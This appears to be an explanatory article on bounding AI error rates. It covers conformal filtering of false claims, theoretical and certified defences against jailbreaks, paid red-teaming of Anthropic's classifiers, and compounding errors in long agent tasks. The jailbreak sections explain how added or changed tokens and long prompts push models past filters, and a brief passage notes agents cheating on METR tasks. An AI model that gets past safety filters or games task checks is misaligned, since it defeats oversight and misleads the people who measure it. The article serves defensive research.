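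Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, try to bound the error rate among the answers people receive. They give each answer an uncertainty score, based partly on how strongly certain layers, which are thought to store facts, change the network's internal numbers. They then set a threshold on this score that guarantees how often the system answers.

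To get from there to a bound on accuracy, suppose the model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right. If the system answers the 500 with the lowest uncertainty, and these include 450 of the 600, it is right on 90 percent of the questions it answers. The bound is calculated the same way, but it uses the model's accuracy on the calibration questions in place of its true accuracy. If the model got 60 of 100 calibration questions right, its true accuracy could easily be 52 percent, and the same calculation would give 78 percent instead of 90. The accuracy guarantee therefore needs a margin for sampling error, although the guarantee on how often the system answers is sound.

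Across six sets of questions, the method averaged 75 percent correct when it answered, the best of the methods tested. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, but a 25 percent error rate is still high for a system designed to withhold unreliable answers.

### When one step depends on another

Mohri and Hashimoto's method judges each claim separately. This is reasonable for a biography, because a person's job doesn't follow from their birthplace. But in a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" is unsupported if the method has deleted "p² = 2q²".

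*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of which reasoning steps depend on which. If the system drops a step, it also drops everything that relies on it, and the guarantee covers both the truth of the remaining steps and the support for them. The proof assumes that someone can construct a suitable graph for every reply, but in practice a GPT model generates the graph.

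This makes the guarantee more meaningful, but one doubtful step can cause the method to discard a whole solution. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that the method removes up to 60 percent of true claims at targets above 90 percent. In the paper's maths experiment, solutions had 7.3 steps on average, and 81 percent of the solutions contained no mistakes. With a target of 97 percent, the original method kept an average of 0.73 steps per solution.

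Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a better scoring rule, using 30 features of each step, and raised this to 1.76 steps, with coverage within half a percentage point of the target. In one case, the original method deleted all 12 steps of a solution, though every step was correct. The solution used a less common technique, so its key steps rarely appeared in the model's other attempts. The trained rule kept nine of the 12 steps. But at targets of 98 and 99 percent, even the trained rule kept nothing, which the researchers attribute to having too few calibration examples.

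Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, check each step as the model writes it and have it write another if the step fails. On a set of physics problems with a target of 90 percent, they report that 91.7 percent of the output was scientifically valid. Their method kept 80 percent of the claims, compared with 65 percent for one that judges claims separately. But only 50.1 percent of the final answers were right. Their definition of validity doesn't require the steps to answer the question, and they acknowledge that it allows consistent non-sequiturs. Two of their tables also give slightly different results for the same system, so the figures need some caution.

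All of these methods rely on exchangeability, but their proofs cover different things.

| Method | What the user gets | What the proof covers | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | A list of answers | At least one right answer, on average within groups defined by the features | Features that capture the groups that matter |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | A trimmed reply | No false claims, on average over all prompts | Extra labelled texts to train the network |
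| Emmenegger and colleagues | A whole reply or an abstention | No false claims, on average, with abstentions counted as correct | Many labelled replies to each calibration prompt |
| Xu and colleagues | An answer or an abstention | How often the system answers | The model's true accuracy, to bound how often its answers are right |
| Mo and colleagues | A chain of steps | Only true and supported steps, on average | A correct graph of how the steps depend on each other |

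### What counts as true

For a system that filters claims, a guarantee of "no false claims" means no claims that the people or programs who labelled the calibration examples would have rejected. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their examples themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and accepted the first two, so a biography that calls a mediocre novelist "brilliant" could pass.

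Rubashevskii and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the labeller and compared it with human judgments on 40 claims. It had an F1 score of 0.898, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of true positives it found. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a correct claim as wrong, which makes the filter stricter than it needs to be. But 40 claims are too few to rule out that it occasionally marks a false claim as correct. If a labeller overlooks the only false claim in 5 percent of the filtered replies, a 90 percent guarantee drops to 85 percent.

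### Whether use resembles calibration

As with the questions about children's doses, the overall rate depends on what people ask. If hard questions rise to half the total in the easy-and-hard example, the rate drops from 90 to 54 percent.

The table of topics gives a more realistic example of the shortfall. If a museum used the single-threshold system, with its 80 percent guarantee, only for texts about artworks, it should expect about 65 percent of those texts to be fully correct.

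If the company knows how the mix has changed, it can correct the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new questions. That doesn't help with kinds of questions missing from the calibration set. Like a clean test, the guarantee also applies only to the version of the model that the company calibrated. People who hunt for prompts that get false claims past the filter break exchangeability too, and no fixed set of ordinary questions can represent theirs.

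### Whether the remaining answer is any use

An empty reply satisfies a guarantee against false claims, so the coverage figure has to be reported with a measure of what remains. For Gemma's texts, both the single threshold and the adaptive ones deleted about 81 percent of the correct claims, leaving fewer than five claims per text. GPT-4's biographies lost only about half of their claims at the same 80 percent target, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the difference was due to the model. A better model should generally lose fewer claims, since it makes fewer false ones and a good score can separate them from the true ones more easily.

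The system also has to turn the remaining claims back into readable prose. Mohri and Hashimoto use GPT-4 for this, and their proof assumes that it neither adds nor removes a claim. Emmenegger and colleagues point out that a language model used this way can introduce new falsehoods. The pharmacy could avoid the problem by showing customers a list of the claims.

Omissions are harder to handle. Suppose the chatbot's draft also contains the claim that people with severe liver disease may need a lower dose, but only two of the five extra replies mention it. The filter keeps the maximum of 4,000 milligrams and drops the exception. Every remaining claim is true, so the reply counts as a success, but it could lead a customer with liver disease to take too much. The pharmacy can link the two claims, as steps are linked in a mathematical proof, so that the system never gives the maximum without the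 exception, but a pharmacist would have to decide in advance which claims need linking.

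## Test the claim against people trying to break it

Measured error rates and conformal guarantees stop holding when people choose prompts to make a system fail. Under certain assumptions, a prompt that brings out bad behaviour always exists, however well the developer has tuned the model. Some defences have proofs, but each proof covers only small changes to a prompt or one forbidden reply at a time. To enforce broad rules about harm, developers use classifiers supported only by test results.

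### What a few hostile users do to the average

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers a million questions a day, and each dangerous reply costs the company $1,000. Ordinary customers get a dangerous reply once in a million questions, which costs about $1,000 a day. Now suppose one question in 10,000 comes from someone trying to make the chatbot fail, and a tenth of these attempts succeed. Amer and colleagues' lower bound on the expected loss per question is then

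α × σ × λ = 0.0001 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $0.01,

or $10,000 a day. The 100 hostile questions cost ten times as much as all the others put together. Making the chatbot ten times more reliable for ordinary customers would save $900 a day and leave the $10,000 untouched.

The company has to estimate all three numbers. The attackers' success rate, σ, is the hardest to estimate because new attackers may be better than the ones the company has tested against.

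### A prompt as evidence

There is a theoretical reason to expect that tuning alone won't stop determined attackers. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. It is as if someone had picked one of two writers before the text began. The ill-behaved writer is picked with a small probability w, which good tuning reduces.

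A prompt changes these odds, because some texts are more typical of one writer than the other. When the model continues a text, the weight of each part depends on how likely that part was to produce the text so far:

odds of the ill-behaved part = w/(1 − w) × (probability of the prompt under the ill-behaved part ÷ its probability under the well-behaved part).

Suppose w is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is e (about 2.7) times as likely under the ill-behaved part. Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part by e, which is one nat of evidence. Those odds are about 1 to 900 after seven sentences, slightly better than even after 14, and about 1,300 to 1 after 21.

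If better tuning cut w a thousandfold, ordinary users would see a huge improvement, but the attacker would need only about seven more sentences, since ln 1,000 is about 6.9.

For the theorem, Wolf and colleagues score the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). They assume that the ill-behaved part has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. They also assume that text written by the ill-behaved part supplies more than β nats of evidence per sentence on average. Then for any ε > 0, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and a length of

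(1/β) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough. With w at one in a million, β at 1 and ε at 0.1, this comes to 17.5, so 18 sentences will do. About 14 of them bring the odds to even, and the rest make the influence of the well-behaved part negligible. The proof uses the fact that if texts of n sentences supply more than βn nats on average, at least one of them must supply more than βn.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models with safety instructions placed before the user's prompt. Under some further assumptions, the attacker's prompt only has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. Conversations are harder for the attacker because the model's polite refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved part.

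### What the theorem assumes

The mixture assumption requires more than splitting a model's training text into good and bad sources, which anyone can do. The theorem needs an ill-behaved part that stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the other part however long the text gets. A model can have a positive probability of bad behaviour without having such a part. One example is a model that writes "bad" once in a thousand words regardless of what came before, so that no prompt can change the rate. An ill-behaved part would write long runs made up mostly of "bad", but this model's probability of writing such runs shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer, and soon falls below any fixed w. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it.

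Real models respond to context, which is much of what makes them useful, so the mixture is a reasonable rough picture of them. Whether it is accurate enough for the theorem to apply is an empirical question.

The theorem also applies only if the product accepts a long enough prompt. The 18-sentence guarantee wouldn't cover a product that accepts only ten sentences, but that product might still be unsafe, because the formula gives a sufficient length and shorter prompts may work too. And the theorem proves only that a prompt exists. An attacker can't see the model's two parts, so finding the prompt may take a lot of work.

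If the developer draws n replies and picks the best-behaved one, the sufficient prompt length grows by only (ln n)/β, or about seven sentences for 1,000 replies when β is 1. But no prompt can get a forbidden reply past an outside filter that blocks all of them. Such a filter is possible for any decidable rule, so the theorem is mainly a warning about rules that no filter can enforce exactly.

Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat, a tuned model that Meta released in 2023. Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so the chat model stood in for the well-behaved part and a copy fine-tuned to behave badly stood in for the other. For agreeableness, one of the two behaviours they studied, each sentence supplied about 20 nats of evidence, enough to multiply the odds by almost 500 million. A curve fitted to the data predicted that the chat model would switch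 after about three sentences, which is roughly when it did. Adding the standard safety instructions delayed the switch by about one sentence.

These results fit the theory, but they don't confirm that a real model is a mixture of this kind, because the researchers trained the ill-behaved stand-in themselves. The experiments also measured the attitudes the model expressed, not whether it would give dangerous instructions.

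The estimate of β was about five times higher for the chat model than for the version without tuning, which would be worrying if it held up. Tuning may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. For instance, if tuning cut w from one in 1,000 to one in a million but raised β from 1 to 5, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from seven sentences to three.

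### Proofs that cover small changes to a prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. Some jailbreaks add text to a harmful request so that a filter no longer recognises the request as harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence called erase-and-check, which provably counters a limited amount of added text.

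Suppose a filter recognises a certain request as harmful, and an attacker adds ten tokens to the end. The system checks the whole prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, up to a limit of, say, 20, and checks again after each removal. After ten removals, only the original request is left, which the filter recognises. The system blocks a prompt if any check finds it harmful, so the attacker can't get this request through by adding 20 or fewer tokens to the end.

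The guarantee is therefore as good as the filter is on plain harmful requests. A filter built on Llama 2 caught 92 percent of 520 such requests, and a smaller model trained for the job caught all 120 in its test. By the 3/n rule, the smaller model's miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 2.5 percent. The proof doesn't cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form, or requests that an attacker rewords instead of adding to.

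More checks also create more chances for a false alarm, though the Llama 2 version still passed 97 percent of safe prompts with up to 20 removals. The running time is a bigger problem. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere in the prompt, the system has to try every combination of removals. Allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with the smaller filter and prompts that averaged about 14 tokens. A 1,000-token prompt has more than 10¹⁵ combinations of six tokens, which is too many to check.

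Randomised smoothing avoids the exhaustive search by checking random variations of the prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) traces it to work on image recognition by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), who added random noise to pictures. Words can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so for text, researchers randomly hide or replace some tokens.

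Suppose a system makes many copies of a prompt, hides each token with a probability of 90 percent, runs a filter on every copy and blocks the prompt if the filter flags more than half of them. If an attacker changes one token, about 90 percent of the copies hide the change, so the share flagged can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Three changes are all hidden in 0.9³, or 73 percent, of copies, so the share can fall by at most 27 points. If the filter flagged 80 percent of the copies of the original request, it will still flag at least 53 percent after any three changes. The guarantee doesn't extend to four changes, which could lower the share to 46 percent. The filter also has to recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its tokens. Hiding fewer tokens would make this easier, but each change would show up in more copies.

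Actual certificates are about this size. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used random replacement with a safety filter based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a standard set of harmful requests, the filter's verdict was guaranteed against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. When the attacker could change only tokens in a block at the end of the prompt, the average was 6.41 for a filter based on Llama 3 8B. An attacker who rewrites a whole sentence changes far more tokens than either guarantee covers.

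Kumar and colleagues explain that their method, erase-and-check, can guarantee more than smoothing because it needs only one copy of the prompt to be flagged, while smoothing needs a majority. In their comparison, the majority requirement meant smoothing could never certify an addition longer than half the number of tokens it removed. Needing only one flag makes it easier to trick erase-and-check into blocking a safe prompt, but few people would want to get their own questions blocked.

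SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, applies the same idea to a model's replies. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, has the model answer each one, and returns a reply that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. Its original proof assumed that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models. The jailbreaks' success rate fell steadily as more characters changed but didn't reach zero, and in one case the fitted curve levelled off at 1.3 percent.

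Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a weaker one, that a jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε after k character changes. For one kind of attack on Llama 2, setting ε at 5 percent requires k to be at least 6, and ten copies of the prompt are then enough to stop the attack 95 percent of the time. One drawback is that the model must generate ten replies to every question. A bigger one is that ε is measured on known attacks. The mathematics is sound, but the 95 percent figure no longer applies if someone invents an attack that survives character changes better. They note that one of the two kinds of attack they tested already survives these changes better than the other.

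### A limit that holds for every prompt

A different approach puts a limit on each reply, whatever the prompt. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) want to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject, so that nobody can get a health chatbot to explain tax fraud. Their method, VALID, pairs a capable general model with a small guide model trained from scratch only on text about the permitted subject.

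The general model drafts a reply of N tokens. The system passes the draft if the general model's probability of writing it is at most 2^(kN) times the guide model's, where k is a number the developer chooses. Otherwise it draws again, up to T times, and then abstains. Whatever the prompt, the probability that the system gives a particular reply y is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y),

where G(y) is the guide model's probability of writing y. The proof is short. On each try, either the system would reject y, or the general model's probability of writing y is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With T tries, the total is at most T times that. The guide model never sees the prompt, so nothing a user types can raise the limit.

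Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and the pharmacy's general model drafts 20 tokens of tax advice. If the guide model gives each token a typical probability of 1/1,024, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 2²⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁰. If the draft is about paracetamol and the guide model gives each token a probability of about 1/16, the limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the reply.

This is a true worst-case claim, but it covers one exact reply at a time. The chance of getting any forbidden reply could be as high as the sum of the limits for every possible forbidden reply, and there are far too many to add up. Emde and colleagues instead report the highest limit among the forbidden replies in a test set. They suggest that a company with ten requests a second, about 315 million a year, might want a limit of around one in a billion if it can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. But if there were 1,000 forbidden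 replies, each at that limit, the company could get about 300 of them a year.

Tighter limits also reduce the number of useful answers. Emde and colleagues tested a system with Llama 3 8B as the general model and a guide model with 184 million parameters. With no limit, the system scored 73.4 percent on a set of questions about medical research.

| Highest limit in the test set | Score on medical questions |
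|---|---|
| No limit | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

With the limit at one in 100,000, the system rejected 15 percent of legitimate replies. Allowing more tries would reduce that, but ten tries would make the limit ten times looser.

The proof works because the guide model isn't given the prompt, but this also causes mistakes. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that may answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because those words are normal in tax advice. The guide model is also too simple to reliably distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. So the pharmacy could use VALID to keep its chatbot from discussing tax, but not from recommending ten times the maximum dose of paracetamol.

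### Classifiers tested by paid attackers

None of these proofs covers enough for rules such as "don't help anyone make a chemical weapon". Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models trained to recognise forbidden content, and pays people to attack them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the reply token by token and could stop it partway.

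The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, because someone making a weapon needs help with every step and a single answer is of limited use. The company invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400 hours. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One person seemed to, but only because a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply.

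That prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version raised refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so they aren't direct evidence about the later version. A 95 percent refusal rate also gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, someone who made 14 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

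In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in the earlier design and replaced it with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. To save money, they added a cheaper classifier that screens conversations first and passes only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

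| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |

The rate halved, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of their 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the systems guarded different Claude models and the rewards and questions changed for the two-stage test.

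The evidence on computing overhead is much clearer. The final version starts with a check that takes very little computing power, using numbers the main model has already computed while writing its reply. This version flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic and needed a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power. If the first version's 23.7 percent overhead is a fair guide, the final version adds roughly 1 percent. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight answers in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

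Successful attacks can also do less damage than the success rate suggests. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreaks of the kind that had beaten the earlier design. The model's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. This drop in accuracy lowers λ in the loss inequality. But one jailbreak reduced accuracy much less than the other, so attackers may be able to find others that reduce it even less.

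The 1,700 hours don't give a limit like 3/n, because the attackers' attempts aren't independent draws from a fixed source. Attackers learn from their failures, and new ones arrive with different skills. Testers also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version during its paid test, but experts outside that programme later found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

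## Add up errors over long tasks

An attacker with a small chance of success on each attempt will probably succeed eventually by trying again. Small chances of error also add up for an agent that has to get many steps right in a row. If the agent errs on 1 percent of steps and never recovers, it completes only about 37 percent of 100-step tasks. Real agents recover from some errors, which raises this rate. A system that checks every step can raise it much further, as long as repeated tries at a step don't all go wrong in the same way.

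### LeCun's argument

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun argues that every token a language model writes has some probability of taking the reply outside the set of reasonable answers. The chance of staying inside that set therefore shrinks exponentially as the reply gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the formula. If each step has an independent, unrecoverable error probability e, the probability of getting all n steps right is

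(1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose the invoice company has an agent do its monthly accounts, which take 100 entries, and any wrong entry makes the final balance wrong. If the agent gets 1 percent of entries wrong, the balance is right 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At an error rate of 0.1 percent, it is right 90 percent of the time. With 1,000 entries, these figures drop to about 0.004 percent and 37 percent.

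The conclusion depends on how small the probability is, as it does in the argument that a softmax model can write any sentence. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun calls "a very strong assumption". Suppose that one month in 100 confuses the agent so badly that it gets every entry wrong, and that it makes no mistakes in the other 99. Its average error rate is still 1 percent per entry, but 99 percent of its balances are right.

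The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. If the agent finds and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, the effective error rate is 0.1 percent and the balance is right 90 percent of the time. It could do this by comparing its balance with the bank statement and looking for the mistake if they differ. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed* points out that a model can write a wrong answer while reasoning and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Claude's machine-checked proofs, which run to millions of lines, would be practically impossible if every error were permanent. Miranda thinks the algebra is correct and the open question is whether its assumptions hold for real systems.

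### Why higher reliability means shorter tasks

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's success rates. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that these curves arise because each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its success rate would then decay exponentially with task length, and its 50 percent horizon would be its half-life. For example, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

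Under this model, or LeCun's formula, a stricter requirement means a shorter task.

| Required success rate | Steps possible at 1% error | Steps possible at 0.1% error | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 | 692 | 1 |
| 80% | 22 | 223 | about 1/3 |
| 90% | 10 | 105 | about 1/7 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | about 1/70 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 1 | about 1/700 |

Each step adds to the chance that the whole task fails. If a customer requires 99 percent reliability instead of 90 percent, the tolerated chance of failure falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, so the task has to be about ten times shorter.

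Progress eventually makes up for this. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so each extra nine of reliability took about two more years. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's more recent estimate of the doubling time, about 129 days. At that pace, a tenfold increase in horizons takes about 14 months.

### How well the half-life fits

METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. From that, Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which is close given the noise. The fit is worse for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, where Ord's model predicts 44 minutes. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete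 Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that 80 percent horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

Horizon estimates for more recent models are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. Research & Development World gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust, and Metavert notes that METR gave no 80 percent figure for Sol. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities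 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

No model has a measured horizon at 99 percent reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar. But a company that needs 99 percent reliability has to extrapolate, and the 80 percent figures suggest that Ord's fractions would be too large.

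### What the curve can't show

The fit is poor partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50 percent success rate across tasks doesn't mean that the model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each one.

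A mix of easy and hard tasks can also make an agent seem to become more reliable as it works. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half 30 minutes. The agent would then complete 59 percent of one-hour tasks and 47 percent of two-hour tasks. With a single half-life, the second figure would be the square of the first, or 35 percent. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall over time because most of the hard tasks fail early, which leaves mainly easy ones.

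Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. In 2026, after other researchers had fitted more flexible curves, Ord concluded that an agent's failure rate probably isn't constant and that it falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves can't support that conclusion either. When the 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, as GPT-5's is, a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task can produce exactly the same curve.

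Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, four runs of a 15-minute task all succeed exactly as often as one run of an hour-long task of the same kind. This holds for any rate, and so for a mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.4 times shorter.

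This could mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or that longer tasks are harder per minute from the start. Zhao proves that success or failure at the end of a task can't distinguish the two. Zhao therefore ran four experiments on two open models, using a task whose steps a program could check one by one. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. LeCun's formula uses the same e for every task length, so it would be too optimistic for tasks like this.

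Difficulty doesn't always rise steadily with task length, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If models failed at a constant rate per minute, a 30-minute task would give them 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute task.

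The formula does better on more uniform work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that, in tests of nine models, exponential decay described the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a certain task length and then failing. A developer who tested only shorter tasks would have had no warning of the failure. The formula gives a reasonable first estimate, but a company should test its agent on tasks as long as the ones it will actually handle.

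### Voting on every step

The invoice company could have the agent make each entry three times, without seeing its other attempts, and keep the majority answer. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of error and the errors are independent, at least two attempts are wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298 percent.

Over 100 entries, the balance is right 97 percent of the time instead of 37 percent, for three times the cost.

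Voting helps here because the company votes on every entry. If the agent instead did the whole accounts three times and the company compared only the final balances, at least two of the three balances would be right just 30 percent of the time. That is worse than a single try, because each full attempt is more likely to be wrong than right.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. At the time, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually failed with more than five or six disks.

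Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The prompt contained the position of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for solving the puzzle: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the turns between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new position, both of which went into the prompt for the next move.

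For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Replies of ordinary length were wrong about once in 1,000 times. At that rate, an answer with a three-vote lead is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the system should solve the whole million-move puzzle 99.9 percent of the time. Without voting, the chance of getting every move right would be less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵.

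The system made every move correctly. Each move took at least three calls, so the full solution took more than three million. Meyerson and colleagues chose a cheap model, which saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

In theory, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the lead needed grows with the logarithm of that number. Having each call do more steps costs far more, since long answers rarely match exactly. By the paper's formula, if the model errs on 1 percent of steps, a million-step task costs roughly 20,000 times as much when each call does 1,000 steps instead of one.

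The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The procedure is known in advance, each move depends only on the current position and the previous move, and each move has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by looking for identical replies. Because the researchers knew the correct moves, they could also measure the error rate beforehand on a sample. A short ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out that many steps. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the ability to work out a plan.

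Much real work is harder to divide up. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent doing this work may need the history that Meyerson and colleagues left out of their prompts. METR also wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task.

### When every try makes the same mistake

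Voting corrects an error only if most of the other tries avoid it. Suppose the agent still gets 1 percent of entries wrong, but some of these errors come from smudged or ambiguous invoices. If it misreads those invoices the same way every time, voting won't correct the errors.

| Share of errors that all three tries make | Chance of a correct balance after 100 entries |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One tenth | 88% |
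| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

If a tenth of the errors are shared, having the agent try more times and vote can't raise the chance of a correct balance above about 90 percent. And if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, extra votes make the system more likely to choose the wrong one.

Even the Hanoi experiment had some shared errors. In a preliminary test, the model attempted 10,000 moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. But in the full experiment, before the researchers filtered out suspicious replies, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than independent errors would explain. One move took 18 votes to settle. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

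They reduced the problem by discarding replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. They also suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky phrasing doesn't cause errors in every attempt.

Shared failures are common on more realistic tasks. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in only about 60 percent of sets. Rerunning an agent on tasks it has failed therefore helps less than you would expect from its average success rate, because it fails many of them every time.

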